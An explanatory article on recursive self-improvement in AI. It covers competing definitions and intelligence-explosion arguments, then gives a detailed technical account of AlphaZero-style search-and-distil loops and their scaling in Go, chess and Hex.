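# Recursive self-improvement in AI: search-and-distil loops and whether their gains compound

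## What is recursive self-improvement, and which loops does it cover?

Recursive self-improvement is a process in which an AI system helps make itself, or its successor, better at producing further improvements. The idea dates from the 1960s and was speculative for decades, but parts of it now describe ordinary work at AI companies. The *Technical primer* (2026) from the AI Security Institute, the British government body that tests advanced AI, reports that AI agents write and run code, repair research infrastructure and carry out experiments, while people still set the priorities and judge the results. How much this speeds up AI progress, and whether faster progress leads to still faster progress, is disputed.

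### How a network gets better

Most current AI systems are neural networks, which are mathematical functions with a very large number of adjustable numbers called weights. A language model such as Anthropic's Claude takes text as input and outputs a probability for every word, or piece of a word, that could come next. During training, a program repeatedly compares the network's output with a target and adjusts the weights slightly to bring the two closer. The weights normally stay fixed during use, so even a long conversation with a language model doesn't change the network the next user gets.

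Chess illustrates the other terms. A strong player looking at a position is immediately drawn to a few moves and ignores the rest. The counterpart in an AI system is its policy, the rule by which it chooses its next move or word, given as a probability for each option. The player also has a sense of who stands better before calculating anything. This corresponds to the system's value, an estimate of how well things will turn out from the present position. The player then thinks for twenty minutes, follows one line after another, and finds that a knight sacrifice that looked absurd wins by force. This corresponds to search, in which the system uses computation at the time of use to generate and compare many candidates before it chooses one.

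Some months later the same pattern turns up in another game, and the player immediately sees the sacrifice that first took twenty minutes to find. Engineers get the same effect deliberately through distillation, in which they train a network to give directly the answers that a slower or stronger process produced. If the policy gave the sacrifice a probability of 2 per cent before the search, training might raise it to 60 per cent.

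Better intuition lets a player look further ahead. Suppose every position offers 30 legal moves. Looking four half-moves ahead (a half-move is one move by one side) means examining 30⁴, or 810,000, lines. A player whose intuition reliably narrows each choice to three moves can look twelve half-moves ahead by examining only 3¹², or 531,441. The deeper analysis provides better material for training the player's intuition, which in turn makes the next analysis deeper. Repeating this cycle gives a search-and-distil loop, which the program AlphaZero used to master chess, shogi and Go.

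The loop also needs a verifier, which scores candidate answers to separate good ones from bad. The player knows that the sacrifice worked because it ended in checkmate; practising a faulty analysis would have made the fault a habit. A verifier can be the rules of a game, a program that checks mathematical proofs, a suite of software tests or another AI model, and these vary greatly in reliability. In *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, a survey of 1,250 papers, Chen, Wang and Qu (2026) use "verifier" only for checkers that come with a guarantee, and call a model that grades answers a "judge". In their account, the scorer determines what "better" means, so every improvement loop rests on the claim that "some signal can substitute for human judgment".

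### From a better answer to accelerating progress

People discussing self-improving AI often fail to distinguish four things: a better answer from longer thinking, a lasting improvement, an improvement that makes the next one easier, and progress that keeps accelerating by itself.

A language model that drafts a solution, criticises it and rewrites it may well produce a better one. But as Chen and colleagues point out, the model doesn't retain its refined outputs after the episode ends. If a user asks the same question the next morning, the model starts again from the same weights and needs as much compute as before.

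An improvement lasts only if something stores it. Some systems adjust their weights during use, and Chen and colleagues describe those changes as lasting for a session. Changes to the program around the model can accumulate indefinitely, and a training phase stores its results in the weights. But a lasting gain does not always help produce further gains. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026) reports that in April 2026 Claude made more than 800 fixes that cut one class of software errors by a factor of a thousand. The company kept the benefit, but there is no obvious way that having fewer of those errors would make Claude much better at the next repair.

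In *Sustained Strong Recursion* (2008), Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the dangers of advanced AI, used a story about money to distinguish a lasting gain from one that compounds. A friend who spends every pay cheque hears about compound interest, buys a $10,000 bond that pays $500 a year, and looks forward to spending an extra $500 every year. The extra income is lasting, but it would compound only if the friend reinvested it. Using each payment to buy more bonds at the same rate would bring the holding to about $16,300 after ten years and the yearly payment to more than $800. The AI equivalent of reinvesting is improving the ability to improve AI. For example, a model that writes faster training code lets a company train a better model sooner, and the better model may then write better training code.

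This kind of reinvestment is harder to demonstrate than repetition. In *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI: A Survey*, Wu, Xu and colleagues (2026) warn that repeated optimisation does not by itself establish recursive improvement. They find that existing systems can retain useful changes and, in limited settings, improve how they produce later ones, but they find no demonstration yet of reliably accelerating self-improvement.

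Acceleration requires more than compounding. The reinvested bond grows by a steady 5 per cent a year; for its growth to accelerate, the interest rate would have to rise as the holding grew. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) defines self-sustaining acceleration as AI progress that keeps accelerating in this way while human labour, computing power and other outside inputs stay fixed. The paper's lead author works at METR, an organisation that measures the abilities of AI systems. The definition holds outside inputs fixed because they have been growing fast. Estimates collected in the paper suggest that staff at the leading companies grew two- to threefold a year between 2023 and 2025, and that AI chips grew about 3.3-fold a year. Any acceleration in those years could have come from AI's own contribution, from the extra people and chips,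 or from both.

### Good's argument and the step it leaves out

The classic argument for accelerating self-improvement comes from the mathematician I. J. Good. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), Good imagined a machine that could far surpass any human in every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one such activity, so this machine could design better machines than people can. Good concluded that "there would then unquestionably be an 'intelligence explosion'".

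The word "unquestionably" is too strong, because Good's premise that each machine can design a better one doesn't determine how much better the next machine will be or how long it will take to design. Suppose the first machine designs a successor 10 points higher on some scale of ability, that successor adds 5 points, the next adds 2.5, and the gains keep halving. Every machine designs a better one, but the total gain never reaches 20 points. If each machine instead adds 10 points and takes a year to do it, progress continues forever at a steady pace. An explosion needs gains that grow with each generation, generations that arrive faster and faster, or some mixture of the two.

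Cunningham and colleagues make the objection in economic terms. The explosion may not follow if new ideas become harder to find, or if part of the loop is held up by a scarce input, such as human judgement or computing power for experiments. Good's premise is about what a machine can do, but his conclusion depends on the rate at which effort produces further ability. That rate has to be measured, and it can change as the easy discoveries run out.

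The phrase "recursive self-improvement" came later. Cunningham and colleagues credit Yudkowsky's writings of 2001 and 2008 with popularizing it, and think it plausible that Yudkowsky coined it. Yudkowsky also coined "seed AI", which the entry *Seed AI* on the discussion site LessWrong defines as a general AI that repeatedly rewrites its own source code without human intervention. According to a later summary of one of the 2008 posts, Yudkowsky expected an improvement process applied to itself either to flatline or to "FOOM" (explode), and thought progress at anything like a human pace extremely unlikely. Present-day AI is a poor test of that prediction because a language model's abilities lie mainly in its weights, not in source code it could read and edit, and improving it still depends on people, chips and data outside the model.

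### What authors now mean by the term

Anthropic and the AI Security Institute define recursive self-improvement by who does the work. In June 2026, Anthropic defined it as an AI system "fully autonomously designing and developing its own successor", and added, "We are not there yet". It treats efficiency gains that compound under human direction as a different future, the one its evidence points towards. In November 2026, the AI Security Institute also used a separate name, "AI R&D automation", for the growing delegation of research work to AI. It noted that full automation of the process, with no need for human intervention, is often called recursive self-improvement.

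Cunningham and colleagues wrote in September 2026 that authors use "recursive self-improvement" inconsistently. Its broadest definition, a technology that contributes to its own improvement, would fit almost any technology in history. They therefore use "self-sustaining acceleration", which describes the pace of progress regardless of whether people or AI do the work. Full automation and self-sustaining acceleration can occur separately. Progress in a fully automated laboratory could slow down if each new idea took more computing power to find than the last, while a laboratory with a large, constant human staff could meet the condition for acceleration if the AI's contribution rose steeply enough.

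Other sources define the term differently. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), the philosopher Toby Ord applies it to everything from cases where humans do almost all of the work to cases where AI does all of it, and he includes gains that quickly fizzle out. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Recursive Self Improvement Initiative* requires that the improved version go on to make further improvements, in a compounding loop. Chen and colleagues call improvement against a fixed, external standard "bounded self-refinement", and count a system as open-ended recursive self-improvement only if it also changes the standard or the machinery of improvement. The bounded kind includes nearly all the papers in their survey, as well as a chess program that improves under fixed rules.

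Claude now writes most of the code at Anthropic. That counts as recursive self-improvement under Ord's definition but not under Anthropic's, because people still choose the direction. Nor does it show whether progress would keep accelerating if outside inputs were held constant. The most useful definition is the literal one, an improvement that makes a system better at producing its next improvement. Full automation and acceleration are then separate questions, each with its own evidence.

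The word "self" also needs care. Salvaggio (2026), in the sceptical essay *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, asks what it refers to. It is rarely one program. An existing model may write code and training examples for a new model with fresh weights, which runs on another company's chips, and people decide at several points what to keep. It is easier to ask which part of this arrangement changes, and how soon that change can help produce another.

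### The loops, from fastest to slowest

Ord calls the time a feedback loop takes to complete one cycle its generation time. It depends mostly on what the loop changes. The times below are order-of-magnitude estimates, and a larger model or a slower test would lengthen any of them.

| Loop | What one turn changes | What happens during a turn | Rough length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | The numbers inside the network | The system attempts tasks, a verifier scores the attempts, and training adjusts the weights | Seconds to hours |
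| Training data | The examples from which the network learns | The system writes or selects problems and answers, a filter removes the bad ones, and the network trains on the rest | Hours to days |
| Scaffold code | The program that gives the model its tools, memory and working procedure | The system edits the program and tries the new version on test tasks | Hours to days |
| Algorithms and chips | The methods of training and running networks, and the hardware underneath | The system proposes a method or design, and engineers test it and put it to use | Days to months for an algorithm, years for a chip |
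| The whole research process | The next model, together with the methods that produced it | AI and people choose questions, run experiments, and train and test a successor | Months |

This order is approximate. A small edit to a scaffold can be quicker than a round of data generation. A new training method may show promise on a small network within hours, but only a large, expensive training run can show whether it helps a leading model. Chips don't fit the order at all, because a design has to be manufactured before it can speed up anything, and a company may release several models in the meantime.

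Anthropic's models give some idea of how fast the whole process runs. The company's best model on a test of research judgement was Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025 and Claude Mythos Preview by April 2026, five months later. The gap between models is an imperfect guide to generation time because companies work on several models at once, so an idea from one model may miss the next release and first take effect in the one after.

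The loops also differ in how easily their gains carry over to the next model. When a company trains a new model from scratch, it loses whatever the fast loop had added to the old weights, unless it includes the old model's answers in the new training data. Algorithms, chips and good data carry over more easily. A scaffold may carry over too, though a procedure that made up for one model's weakness can be useless to a model that doesn't have that weakness. The slow loops also affect the fast ones, because a better chip makes every later round of weight training cheaper.

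Short turns are valuable because gains can compound more often. A loop that adds 2 per cent to a system's ability every week makes it 2.8 times as able after a year, whereas a loop that adds 50 per cent once a year makes it 1.5 times as able. This comparison assumes that the weekly gain stays at 2 per cent all year. Ord points out that many of the loops take far longer than a week, potentially months or years, so progress comes in steps, with a wait before each new system can contribute to the next.

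## How does AlphaZero turn search into a better network?

AlphaZero runs a search-and-distil loop, in which it searches for good moves and then trains its network to choose those moves without searching. DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, first did this in AlphaGo Zero, a program that plays Go. In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a 19-by-19 grid, each trying to surround more territory than the other.

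DeepMind's earlier Go programs first learned from human games. AlphaGo Lee, which beat the champion Lee Sedol in March 2016, used one network to propose moves, and judged positions both with a second network and by quickly playing them out to the end. In *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues (2017) replaced both networks and the playouts with a single network that started from random weights and learned only from games against itself. They still supplied the rules, a network structure suited to the board, and the fact that rotating or reflecting a Go position doesn't change its meaning.

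### The network's two outputs

AlphaGo Zero's network takes in the current position, the seven positions before it and the colour to move. It outputs a policy, p, which gives a probability for each of the 361 points on the board and for passing. It also outputs a value, v, which is a number between −1 (a certain loss) and +1 (a certain win) for the player to move. A value of 0.10 corresponds to a 55 per cent chance of winning.

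Both outputs are useless at first because the weights are random. They improve through games the program plays against itself, searching before every move.

### How one search works

The program uses Monte Carlo tree search, which builds a tree of possible continuations from many short explorations, or simulations. For each move in the tree, it stores the network's probability for the move (P), the number of simulations that have gone through it (N), and the average value of the positions those simulations reached (Q). A simulation has three steps:

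1. Starting from the current position, the program repeatedly follows the move with the highest score, Q + U, until it reaches a position that isn't yet in the tree.
2. The network evaluates the new position once. Its p supplies the value of P for each move available there, and its v estimates who stands better.
3. The program carries v back along the path, adding 1 to each move's N and updating each Q. It reverses the sign at alternate levels, because a good position for one player is a bad one for the other.

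If four simulations through a move have averaged 0.10 and a fifth returns 0.60, for example, that move's Q rises to 0.20.

The other part of the score, U, is a bonus for exploration:

U = k × P × √(total visits) / (1 + N)

Here "total visits" counts simulations through all the moves in that position, and k is a constant that controls how widely the program explores. A move to which the network gives a high probability starts with a large bonus, which shrinks as the program visits that move. When the visits are in the same proportions as the network's probabilities, all the bonuses are about equal, and the next simulation goes to the move with the highest Q. The search therefore departs from the network's preferences when lookahead gives other moves higher values.

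Suppose a position has three legal moves, and the network gives them probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. In training, AlphaGo Zero ran 1,600 simulations for each move it played, which took about 0.4 seconds. With k set to 1, the Q values in this invented example would lead to roughly the visits shown.

| Move | Network's probability P | Visits N | Average value Q | Bonus U | Q + U | Search probability π |
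|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 | 400 | 0.10 | 0.060 | 0.160 | 0.25 |
| B | 0.3 | 1,100 | 0.15 | 0.011 | 0.161 | 0.6875 |
| C | 0.1 | 100 | 0.12 | 0.040 | 0.160 | 0.0625 |

The network preferred A, but lookahead gave B a higher value, so B received most of the visits. The final scores are almost equal because each visit to the leading move shrinks its bonus and lets the others catch up. *Accelerating Monte-Carlo Tree Search with Optimized Posterior Policies* (Frankston and Howard, 2026) shows the scores converging like this as simulations accumulate. Move C has a better average than A but a quarter as many visits, so the visit counts still partly reflect the network's original preference.

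The last column gives each move's share of the visits. These shares, called search probabilities and written π, are the improved policy that the network is trained to copy. For the first 30 moves of a training game, AlphaGo Zero picks its move at random according to π, so it would play B about 69 per cent of the time. After that it plays the most visited move. It also mixes random noise into the network's probabilities for the current position, with a weight of 25 per cent, so that the search sometimes examines moves the network rates as unlikely.

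### From visit counts to new weights

When a game ends, the rules determine the winner. For every position in the game, the program stores the search probabilities π and the result z, which is +1 if the player to move went on to win and −1 if that player lost. Training then adjusts the weights, written θ, to reduce this quantity, called the loss:

(z − v)² − πᵀ log p + c‖θ‖²

The first term is the squared error of the value. The second is the cross-entropy, which is large when the network gives a low probability to moves the search favoured. The third is a small penalty on large weights, which makes the network less likely to fit chance features of particular games.

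In the example, the cross-entropy before training is −(0.25 ln 0.6 + 0.6875 ln 0.3 + 0.0625 ln 0.1), or about 1.10. It is lowest when the network's probabilities match π exactly. That minimum is about 0.78 rather than zero because the search divided its visits among three moves, so training can reduce the cross-entropy by at most about 0.32.

The value term also has a minimum. If the network gave the position a value v of 0.10 and the player to move won, the squared error is (1 − 0.10)², or 0.81, and training pushes v upwards. One result is weak evidence, since a blunder 50 moves later may have decided the game. But the network trains on many similar positions, and the squared error is lowest when v equals their average result. If players win 60 per cent of games from such positions and lose the rest, the best v is 0.20.

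The network now gives B a higher probability and A a lower one, and its estimate of who is winning is slightly better. It doesn't store the 1,600 simulations behind this change. Because the same weights serve every position, the update also changes the network's output in similar positions. This is essential in Go, where an exact position from the middle of a game is unlikely to recur. Each update uses 2,048 positions drawn from the latest 500,000 games, so a single position has only a slight effect.

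Suppose, however, that training did bring the network's probabilities to 0.25, 0.69 and 0.06. If the program searched the same position again and found the same average values, B would receive about 1,410 of the 1,600 visits, up from 1,100. But the values would probably change, because the extra simulations would look further into the replies to B. If the opponent had a strong reply, B's average would fall and more visits would go to the other moves.

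AlphaGo Zero tested new weights before using them to generate games. After every 1,000 training steps, the latest network played 400 games against the best network so far, both using search. The latest network replaced the best one only if it won more than 55 per cent of the games, a margin meant to rule out luck. The best network then produced the next 25,000 training games.

### Why search plays better than the network

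In the AlphaGo Zero paper, Silver and colleagues say that the search probabilities "usually" select much stronger moves than the network's own probabilities. One reason is that looking ahead can correct a first impression. In a small one-player game described by Frankston and Howard, going left ends the game with a score of 1, while going right leads to a second choice, between scores of −3 and 2. A player who chooses at random would average −0.5 after going right, so going left looks better. But a player who looks ahead will choose the 2. Starting from a network with no preferences, Frankston and Howard's search estimated after 1,003 simulations that going right was worth 1.98, and gave it a probability of 98.4 per cent.

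AlphaZero's search also helps by averaging the network's evaluations over many positions. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) points out that the network's stray errors tend to cancel in this average. Traditional chess programs use alpha-beta search, which assumes that each side will choose the move with the best evaluation, and so can carry the largest error up to the current position. However, averaging doesn't remove errors that the evaluations share. If the network overrates every position with a certain weakness, the average will also be too high.

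Real game results can correct shared errors like that. If the network consistently overrates a type of position, the program will lose more games from it than v predicts, and training will lower v. When a simulation reaches the end of a game, the search also uses the actual score under the rules instead of the network's estimate. Without these results and scores, the network would be training on its own estimates. But the results come from games between equal players that both search, so v estimates the chance of winning against that kind of opponent.

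### When improvement is guaranteed

The loop is an approximate form of policy iteration, which alternates between two steps. The first works out how good each move is if the player follows the current policy from then on. The second changes the policy to choose the move with the highest value in every position. *Simulation-based search* (Silver and Barreto, 2022) explains that the new policy is guaranteed to be at least as good as the old one in every position, and is equally good in all of them only if the old one was already optimal. With a finite number of positions and moves, policy iteration reaches an optimal policy in a finite number of rounds.

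Policy iteration takes two rounds to solve Frankston and Howard's small game. The first round corrects the second choice but still goes left at the start, because it calculates the value of going right under the old random policy. In the second round, the value of going right rises to 2, so the policy goes right. A search that looks two moves ahead finds this immediately, so search can replace several rounds of policy iteration for positions close to the current one.

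AlphaGo Zero doesn't meet the conditions for the guarantee. Go has too many positions for the program to update each one, the program estimates values from a sample of games, and its network can only approximate the policy that the search produces. Silver and Barreto describe the improvement step in AlphaZero as heuristic, meaning that it works in practice but has no proof.

Grill, Altché and colleagues (2020), in *Monte-Carlo Tree Search as Regularized Policy Optimization*, came closer to explaining why it works. They showed that the visit shares approximate the solution to a precise problem, which is to find the probabilities y that maximise

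Σ y × Q − λ × KL(P, y)

The first part is the average value of the moves chosen under y. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far y is from the network's probabilities P and is zero only when the two are the same. The weight λ is roughly k divided by the square root of the number of simulations. The search therefore favours high-value moves, with a penalty for departing from P that shrinks as more simulations are run.

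With the values in the table, the exact solution is 0.25, 0.69 and 0.06, which matches the visit shares to two decimal places. With the same values but only 16 simulations, the solution would be 0.56, 0.34 and 0.10, close to the network's first guess. With 160,000 simulations, it would be 0.03, 0.96 and 0.01.

This formula gives a simple proof of improvement. Leaving the network's probabilities unchanged carries no penalty, so the best y must score at least as high as those probabilities do. Since the penalty is never negative, the average value under y must also be at least as high. In the example it rises from 0.117 to 0.136, which adds about one percentage point to the chance of winning. The proof assumes that the Q values are correct, and it applies to the exact solution, which the visit counts only approximate.

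The approximation is poor when simulations are few. A good move the program discovers late has no time to collect visits, and a move it never tries can't improve at all. Grill and colleagues tested this on the video game Ms. Pac-Man, which has at most 18 actions. They used MuZero, a successor to AlphaZero that learns a model of the game instead of receiving the rules. With 5 simulations per move, a version using the exact solution learned faster and reached much higher scores than the original. Most of the gain came from giving the network a better target to copy. With about 24 simulations or more, the two versions performed similarly.

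*Policy Improvement by Planning with Gumbel* (Danihelka, Guez and colleagues, 2022) gives an example in which search makes the policy worse. Three moves have true values of 0, 0 and 1, and the network gives them probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. Choosing moves with these probabilities earns 0.2 on average. A search with two simulations that examines only the two most probable moves earns 0, because it never tries the third.

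Their remedy is to choose which moves to examine at random, weighted by the network's probabilities. The program draws a random number for each move from the Gumbel distribution and adds it to the logarithm of the move's probability. The move with the highest total is an exact random draw from the network's policy, and the top few totals give a set of different moves to examine. After the search, the program adds to each total an amount that rises with the move's value, and plays the move with the highest new total. If this differs from the original draw, its value must be at least as high. The average result therefore can't be worse than the network's own, provided the search has evaluated the moves correctly. In the three-move case, the good move is among the two examined about 49 per cent of the time, so the average result can rise from 0.2 to as much as 0.49.

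In Danihelka and colleagues' experiments on a 9-by-9 Go board, the ordinary version of MuZero failed to learn with 16 or fewer simulations per move, while the Gumbel version learned reliably with two. On the full board, with 400 simulations, the Gumbel version matched or exceeded the original. AlphaGo Zero lacked a formal guarantee, but it used 1,600 simulations, far more than the numbers at which its method fails.

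### Expert Iteration and the pace of learning

Anthony, Tian and Barber (2017), working in London, independently developed the same loop in *Thinking Fast and Slow with Deep Learning and Tree Search* and called it Expert Iteration. They published their first version after DeepMind had submitted the AlphaGo Zero paper but before that paper appeared. They call the search the expert and the network the apprentice. The apprentice plays games, the expert analyses positions from them, and a new apprentice learns to imitate the analysis. The new apprentice then guides the search, which makes the expert stronger.

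In their account, how fast the loop learns depends on how much better the expert (the search) plays than the apprentice (the network), which limits what the apprentice can gain in one round, and on how much of that gap training closes. Suppose the search is 200 Elo points stronger than the network, enough to win about 75 per cent of games against it. If training closes 60 per cent of the gap, the network gains 120 points. Running more simulations may widen the gap, but it also makes every training example slower to produce, and the search already takes up most of the running time.

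Anthony and colleagues tested each half of the loop on Hex, a game in which each player tries to connect two opposite sides of a board of hexagons. They first trained a network to imitate a plain tree search that used 10,000 simulations per move and no network. After further training on positions from its own games, the network played about as well without search as the search it had imitated, winning 87 of 162 games against it.

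They then used the network to guide the search. The guided search won 97 per cent of its games against the plain search. Consulting the network made the search about half as fast, so a fair comparison is to give the plain search twice as many simulations. With that doubling, the plain search won only 56 per cent of its games against the original version. The trained network therefore improved play far more than the extra simulations did. However, this test measures the first turn of the loop, when the search had no learned guidance and had the most to gain from it.

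In one of their experiments, training on visit shares worked better than training on the chosen move alone. The two networks were about equally bad at predicting the search's choice, with error rates of 47.7 and 47.0 per cent, but the one trained on visit shares was about 50 Elo points stronger. Training on visit shares penalises a network only slightly for confusing two moves that are almost equally good, so it concentrates on the decisions that matter.

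Later in training, Anthony and colleagues' networks played better without search than earlier networks had played with it. The networks had retained what earlier searches found, and the next searches built on that. This is direct evidence of compounding, in the limited sense that one round's gain strengthened the next round's search.

### The AlphaGo Zero training runs

DeepMind's first full run of AlphaGo Zero lasted about three days and produced 4.9 million games. After three hours the program was greedily capturing stones, as human beginners do. By 19 hours its games showed the basics of influence and territory. But it was slow to learn "ladders", long capturing sequences that are among the first things human players learn.

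AlphaGo Zero overtook AlphaGo Lee after 36 hours of training, although AlphaGo Lee had trained for several months. After 72 hours, it beat AlphaGo Lee 100–0 under the same conditions as the Lee Sedol match. AlphaGo Zero ran on one machine with four TPUs, Google's chips for neural networks, while AlphaGo Lee used 48.

Part of that score came from AlphaGo Zero's better network design. When Silver and colleagues trained different designs on the same games, switching to a more modern type of network added over 600 Elo points, and combining policy and value in one network added around 600 more. They also trained a network with AlphaGo Zero's design to predict the moves in human games, which gives a cleaner test of the loop. This network predicted professional players' moves more accurately than AlphaGo Zero did (54 per cent against 49 per cent), but AlphaGo Zero was beating it within the first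 24 hours of training. Imitating people gave the network a better start, but its training targets stayed at the human level, while AlphaGo Zero's targets improved along with its search.

A second run used a network about twice as deep and played 29 million games over about 40 days. The resulting program beat AlphaGo Master by 89 games to 11. Master, which had won 60–0 online against top professionals, used the same learning method but started from human games and included hand-designed features. Even after the longer run, search added more than 2,000 Elo points to the network's strength alone.

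### What AlphaZero changed

AlphaZero applied the method to chess and to shogi, a Japanese relative of chess in which players can return captured pieces to the board as their own. DeepMind released preliminary results in December 2017. A year later, the full evaluation in *AlphaZero* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2018), published in *Science*, confirmed and updated those results.

Most of the changes from AlphaGo Zero removed features specific to Go. AlphaGo Zero estimated the probability of winning, but chess and shogi games can end in draws, so AlphaZero estimates the expected result, counting a draw as 0. It doesn't use rotations and reflections of the board, because a chess position changes meaning when turned around. It uses the same settings for all three games, except for the exploration noise, which it adjusts to the usual number of legal moves. It still trains a separate network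 from scratch for each game.

AlphaZero also dropped the 400-game test. It kept one network, updated it continually, and generated games with the latest weights. Improvements therefore reached the search sooner, but nothing blocked an update that made the program worse. AlphaZero used 800 simulations per move in training, half as many as AlphaGo Zero.

| Game | Training time | Training games | When it first overtook an established program | Result of a 100-game match after training |
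|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | 9 hours | 44 million | Stockfish, after 4 hours | 28 wins, 72 draws and no losses against Stockfish |
| Shogi | 12 hours | 24 million | Elmo, in under 2 hours | 90 wins, 2 draws and 8 losses against Elmo |
| Go | 34 hours | 21 million | AlphaGo Lee, after 8 hours | 60 wins and 40 losses against the three-day AlphaGo Zero |

The short training times depended on a lot of hardware. AlphaZero used 5,000 TPUs to generate games and 64 newer TPUs to train the networks, so most of the hardware went into producing examples. In chess, the trained program examined about 80,000 positions a second, compared with 70 million for Stockfish. It still won the match because its network focused the search on a few promising lines.

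AlphaZero slightly outperformed AlphaGo Zero at Go, 60–40, without using the game's symmetries, a result the textbook *Learning to Play* (2026) calls interesting. The score is weak evidence that the new method learns more efficiently, because AlphaZero had trained on more than four times as many games. The chess and shogi results are more informative. They show that the loop could match the best existing programs in games with different rules, without human examples or hand-written strategy.

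## Where does the loop stop in board games?

In theory, a search-and-distil loop stops when search returns the same move probabilities as the network. Training then has nothing to correct, so the network stays the same. The loop can get close to this point in small games, but in Go, DeepMind's training runs ended while search still made the network play much better.

### A policy that search can't improve

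AlphaZero's search scores each move by adding an exploration bonus to the move's average value. Frankston and Howard point out that the visit counts approximate the policy that makes these scores equal for every move. The loop stops when that policy is the same as the network's own. The bonuses are then all equal, so the values must be equal too. Every move the network still considers therefore has the same value, and shifting probability among them gains nothing.

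The gains shrink as the loop approaches its stopping point. In the earlier example with three legal moves, a network that copied the search result exactly would raise the best move's probability from 0.30 to 0.69. If the moves' values stayed fixed, three more rounds would raise it to 0.88, 0.96 and 0.98. The average value of the moves played would rise by 0.019 in the first round, then by 0.009, 0.003 and 0.001. The whole loop can keep going for longer, because better play late in the game changes the values of earlier moves.

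Stopping there means perfect play only if the values are correct and the network hasn't given a better move a probability of zero. Such a move gets no exploration bonus, so the search may never try it. Search can also fail to correct the network's mistakes if the network misjudges every position the search reaches.

In small games, the loop reaches perfect or near-perfect play. Neumann and Gros (2022), in *Scaling Laws for a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model*, trained AlphaZero players of many sizes on Connect Four, which computers have solved. The largest came within 10 Elo points of a program that never makes a mistake, and increasing the network size then brought no further gain.

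### The gap AlphaGo Zero left

Go is far from solved, and after AlphaGo Zero's 40-day training run, the network alone still lacked much of the strength that search gave it. Silver and colleagues entered the trained network in a tournament in two forms. One played the move the network rated most probable, without lookahead, and reached 3,055 Elo. The other searched for five seconds per move and reached 5,185.

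The gap is 2,130 points. Under the Elo formula, a player rated d points below an opponent has an expected score of 1 / (1 + 10^(d/400)) per game, which at 2,130 points is about one game in 211,000. Nobody could play enough games to check this figure. It comes from linking results against opponents of intermediate strength, so it indicates the size of the gap and is not a measured frequency.

Distillation had still achieved a lot. AlphaGo Fan, which beat the European champion in 2015, was rated 3,144 while running a search on 176 graphics processors. AlphaGo Zero's network, playing without search, was rated only 89 points lower, which gives it an expected score of about 37 per cent against AlphaGo Fan.

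Part of the gap comes from the test conditions, because the network learned from searches lasting about 0.4 seconds and the tournament allowed five. The rest arises because a network does the same fixed amount of calculation for every position, while a search evaluates thousands of positions and can follow one line for dozens of moves. AlphaGo Zero therefore stopped well short of the theoretical end point, with the network learning little more from search even though search still found much better moves than the network did alone.

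### What more strength costs in Hex

The fullest measurements of this levelling off come from the connection game Hex. Its rules are the same on any size of board, so an experimenter can make the game harder in small steps by enlarging the board. Jones (2021), in *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, trained about 200 AlphaZero models on boards from 3×3 to 9×9. The networks ranged from one layer with a single artificial neuron to eight layers of 1,024 neurons each. Jones saved 2,800 versions at different stages of training and had them play one another, with 1,024 games for each pair and about 700 million in all. MoHex, a program that plays perfectly on boards of these sizes, set the top of the scale for playing strength.

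Every training run followed an S-shaped curve, starting at random play, climbing, and settling on a plateau that depended on the network. Jones then took the best result from any network at each level of training computation. Where the curve of these best results was climbing, ten times as much computation added about 500 Elo points, whatever the board size. A player with twice its opponent's training computation won about two games in three.

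A simple model gives the same odds. Each player draws as many random numbers as it has units of computation, and the highest number wins. A player with twice as much computation as its opponent therefore wins two-thirds of the time. Jones suggests that training may work a little like this, with an agent building up a pool of strategies in proportion to its computation, but says the match may be a coincidence.

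Progress on fixed hardware slows down when each 500-point gain takes a tenfold increase in total computation. A player that has trained for one day needs nine more days to gain the next 500 points, and another ninety to gain the 500 after that. Harder games also need more computation. The amount needed for perfect play rose sevenfold with each step in board size, so 9×9 needed nearly 120,000 times as much as 3×3. Even so, the best 9×9 run took just under three hours on one graphics card.

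Jones also measured how far training can replace search. The 9×9 players used searches of 1 to 512 positions, and Jones compared combinations of training and search that gave the same strength. Ten times as much training computation made up for cutting the computation used in play to about a fifteenth, until the search had shrunk to a single position.

At this exchange rate, entirely replacing a search that uses 64 times as much compute as a single evaluation would take about 34 times as much training, and replacing one that uses 512 times as much would take about 200 times. If the same rate held for Go, replacing the 1,600-simulation searches used in AlphaGo Zero's training would take about 530 times the original training, extending a 40-day run to 58 years. This is a long extrapolation from a small game, but it suggests why the gap in Go was still so wide.

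Whether the exchange saves compute overall depends on how much people will use the player, because training uses a lot of compute once, while search uses some on every move. Increasing training compute tenfold adds nine times the original amount and cuts search compute to one-fifteenth. This reduces the total if all future searches would otherwise use more than about 9.6 times the original training compute. A Go program that analyses games for millions of people could pass that threshold, unlike one built for a single match.

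Jones had expected that improving play would take much less computation during a game than during training, because search has to find a good answer for only one position, while training has to improve the network across all of them. Jones was therefore surprised that training could replace search so easily.

### Network size, thinking time and narrow play

Neumann and Gros found a similar pattern in Connect Four and in Pentago, a game in which players rotate a quarter of the board after each move. With enough training, doubling the size of the network added about 105 Elo points in both games. Each tenfold increase in computation added about 220 points, less than in Hex. This multiplied the odds of winning by about 3.5, compared with about 18 in Hex. Neumann and Gros don't know why the rates differ, though the games and the shapes of the networks were both different.

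They also found that the best network size grows with the available computation, by a factor of about four for every tenfold increase. By this standard, AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero were too small, perhaps by a factor of up to 100. The long, nearly flat ends of their training curves are consistent with this, because a small network that has stopped learning gains little from further games. But the estimate assumes that a rule found with simple networks and small games also holds for Go, chess and shogi. DeepMind also had a good reason to prefer smaller networks. A larger network takes longer to evaluate each position, so the program can search fewer positions in the same time. When Neumann and Gros gave Connect Four players equal computation for each move, strength rose with network size only up to a point.

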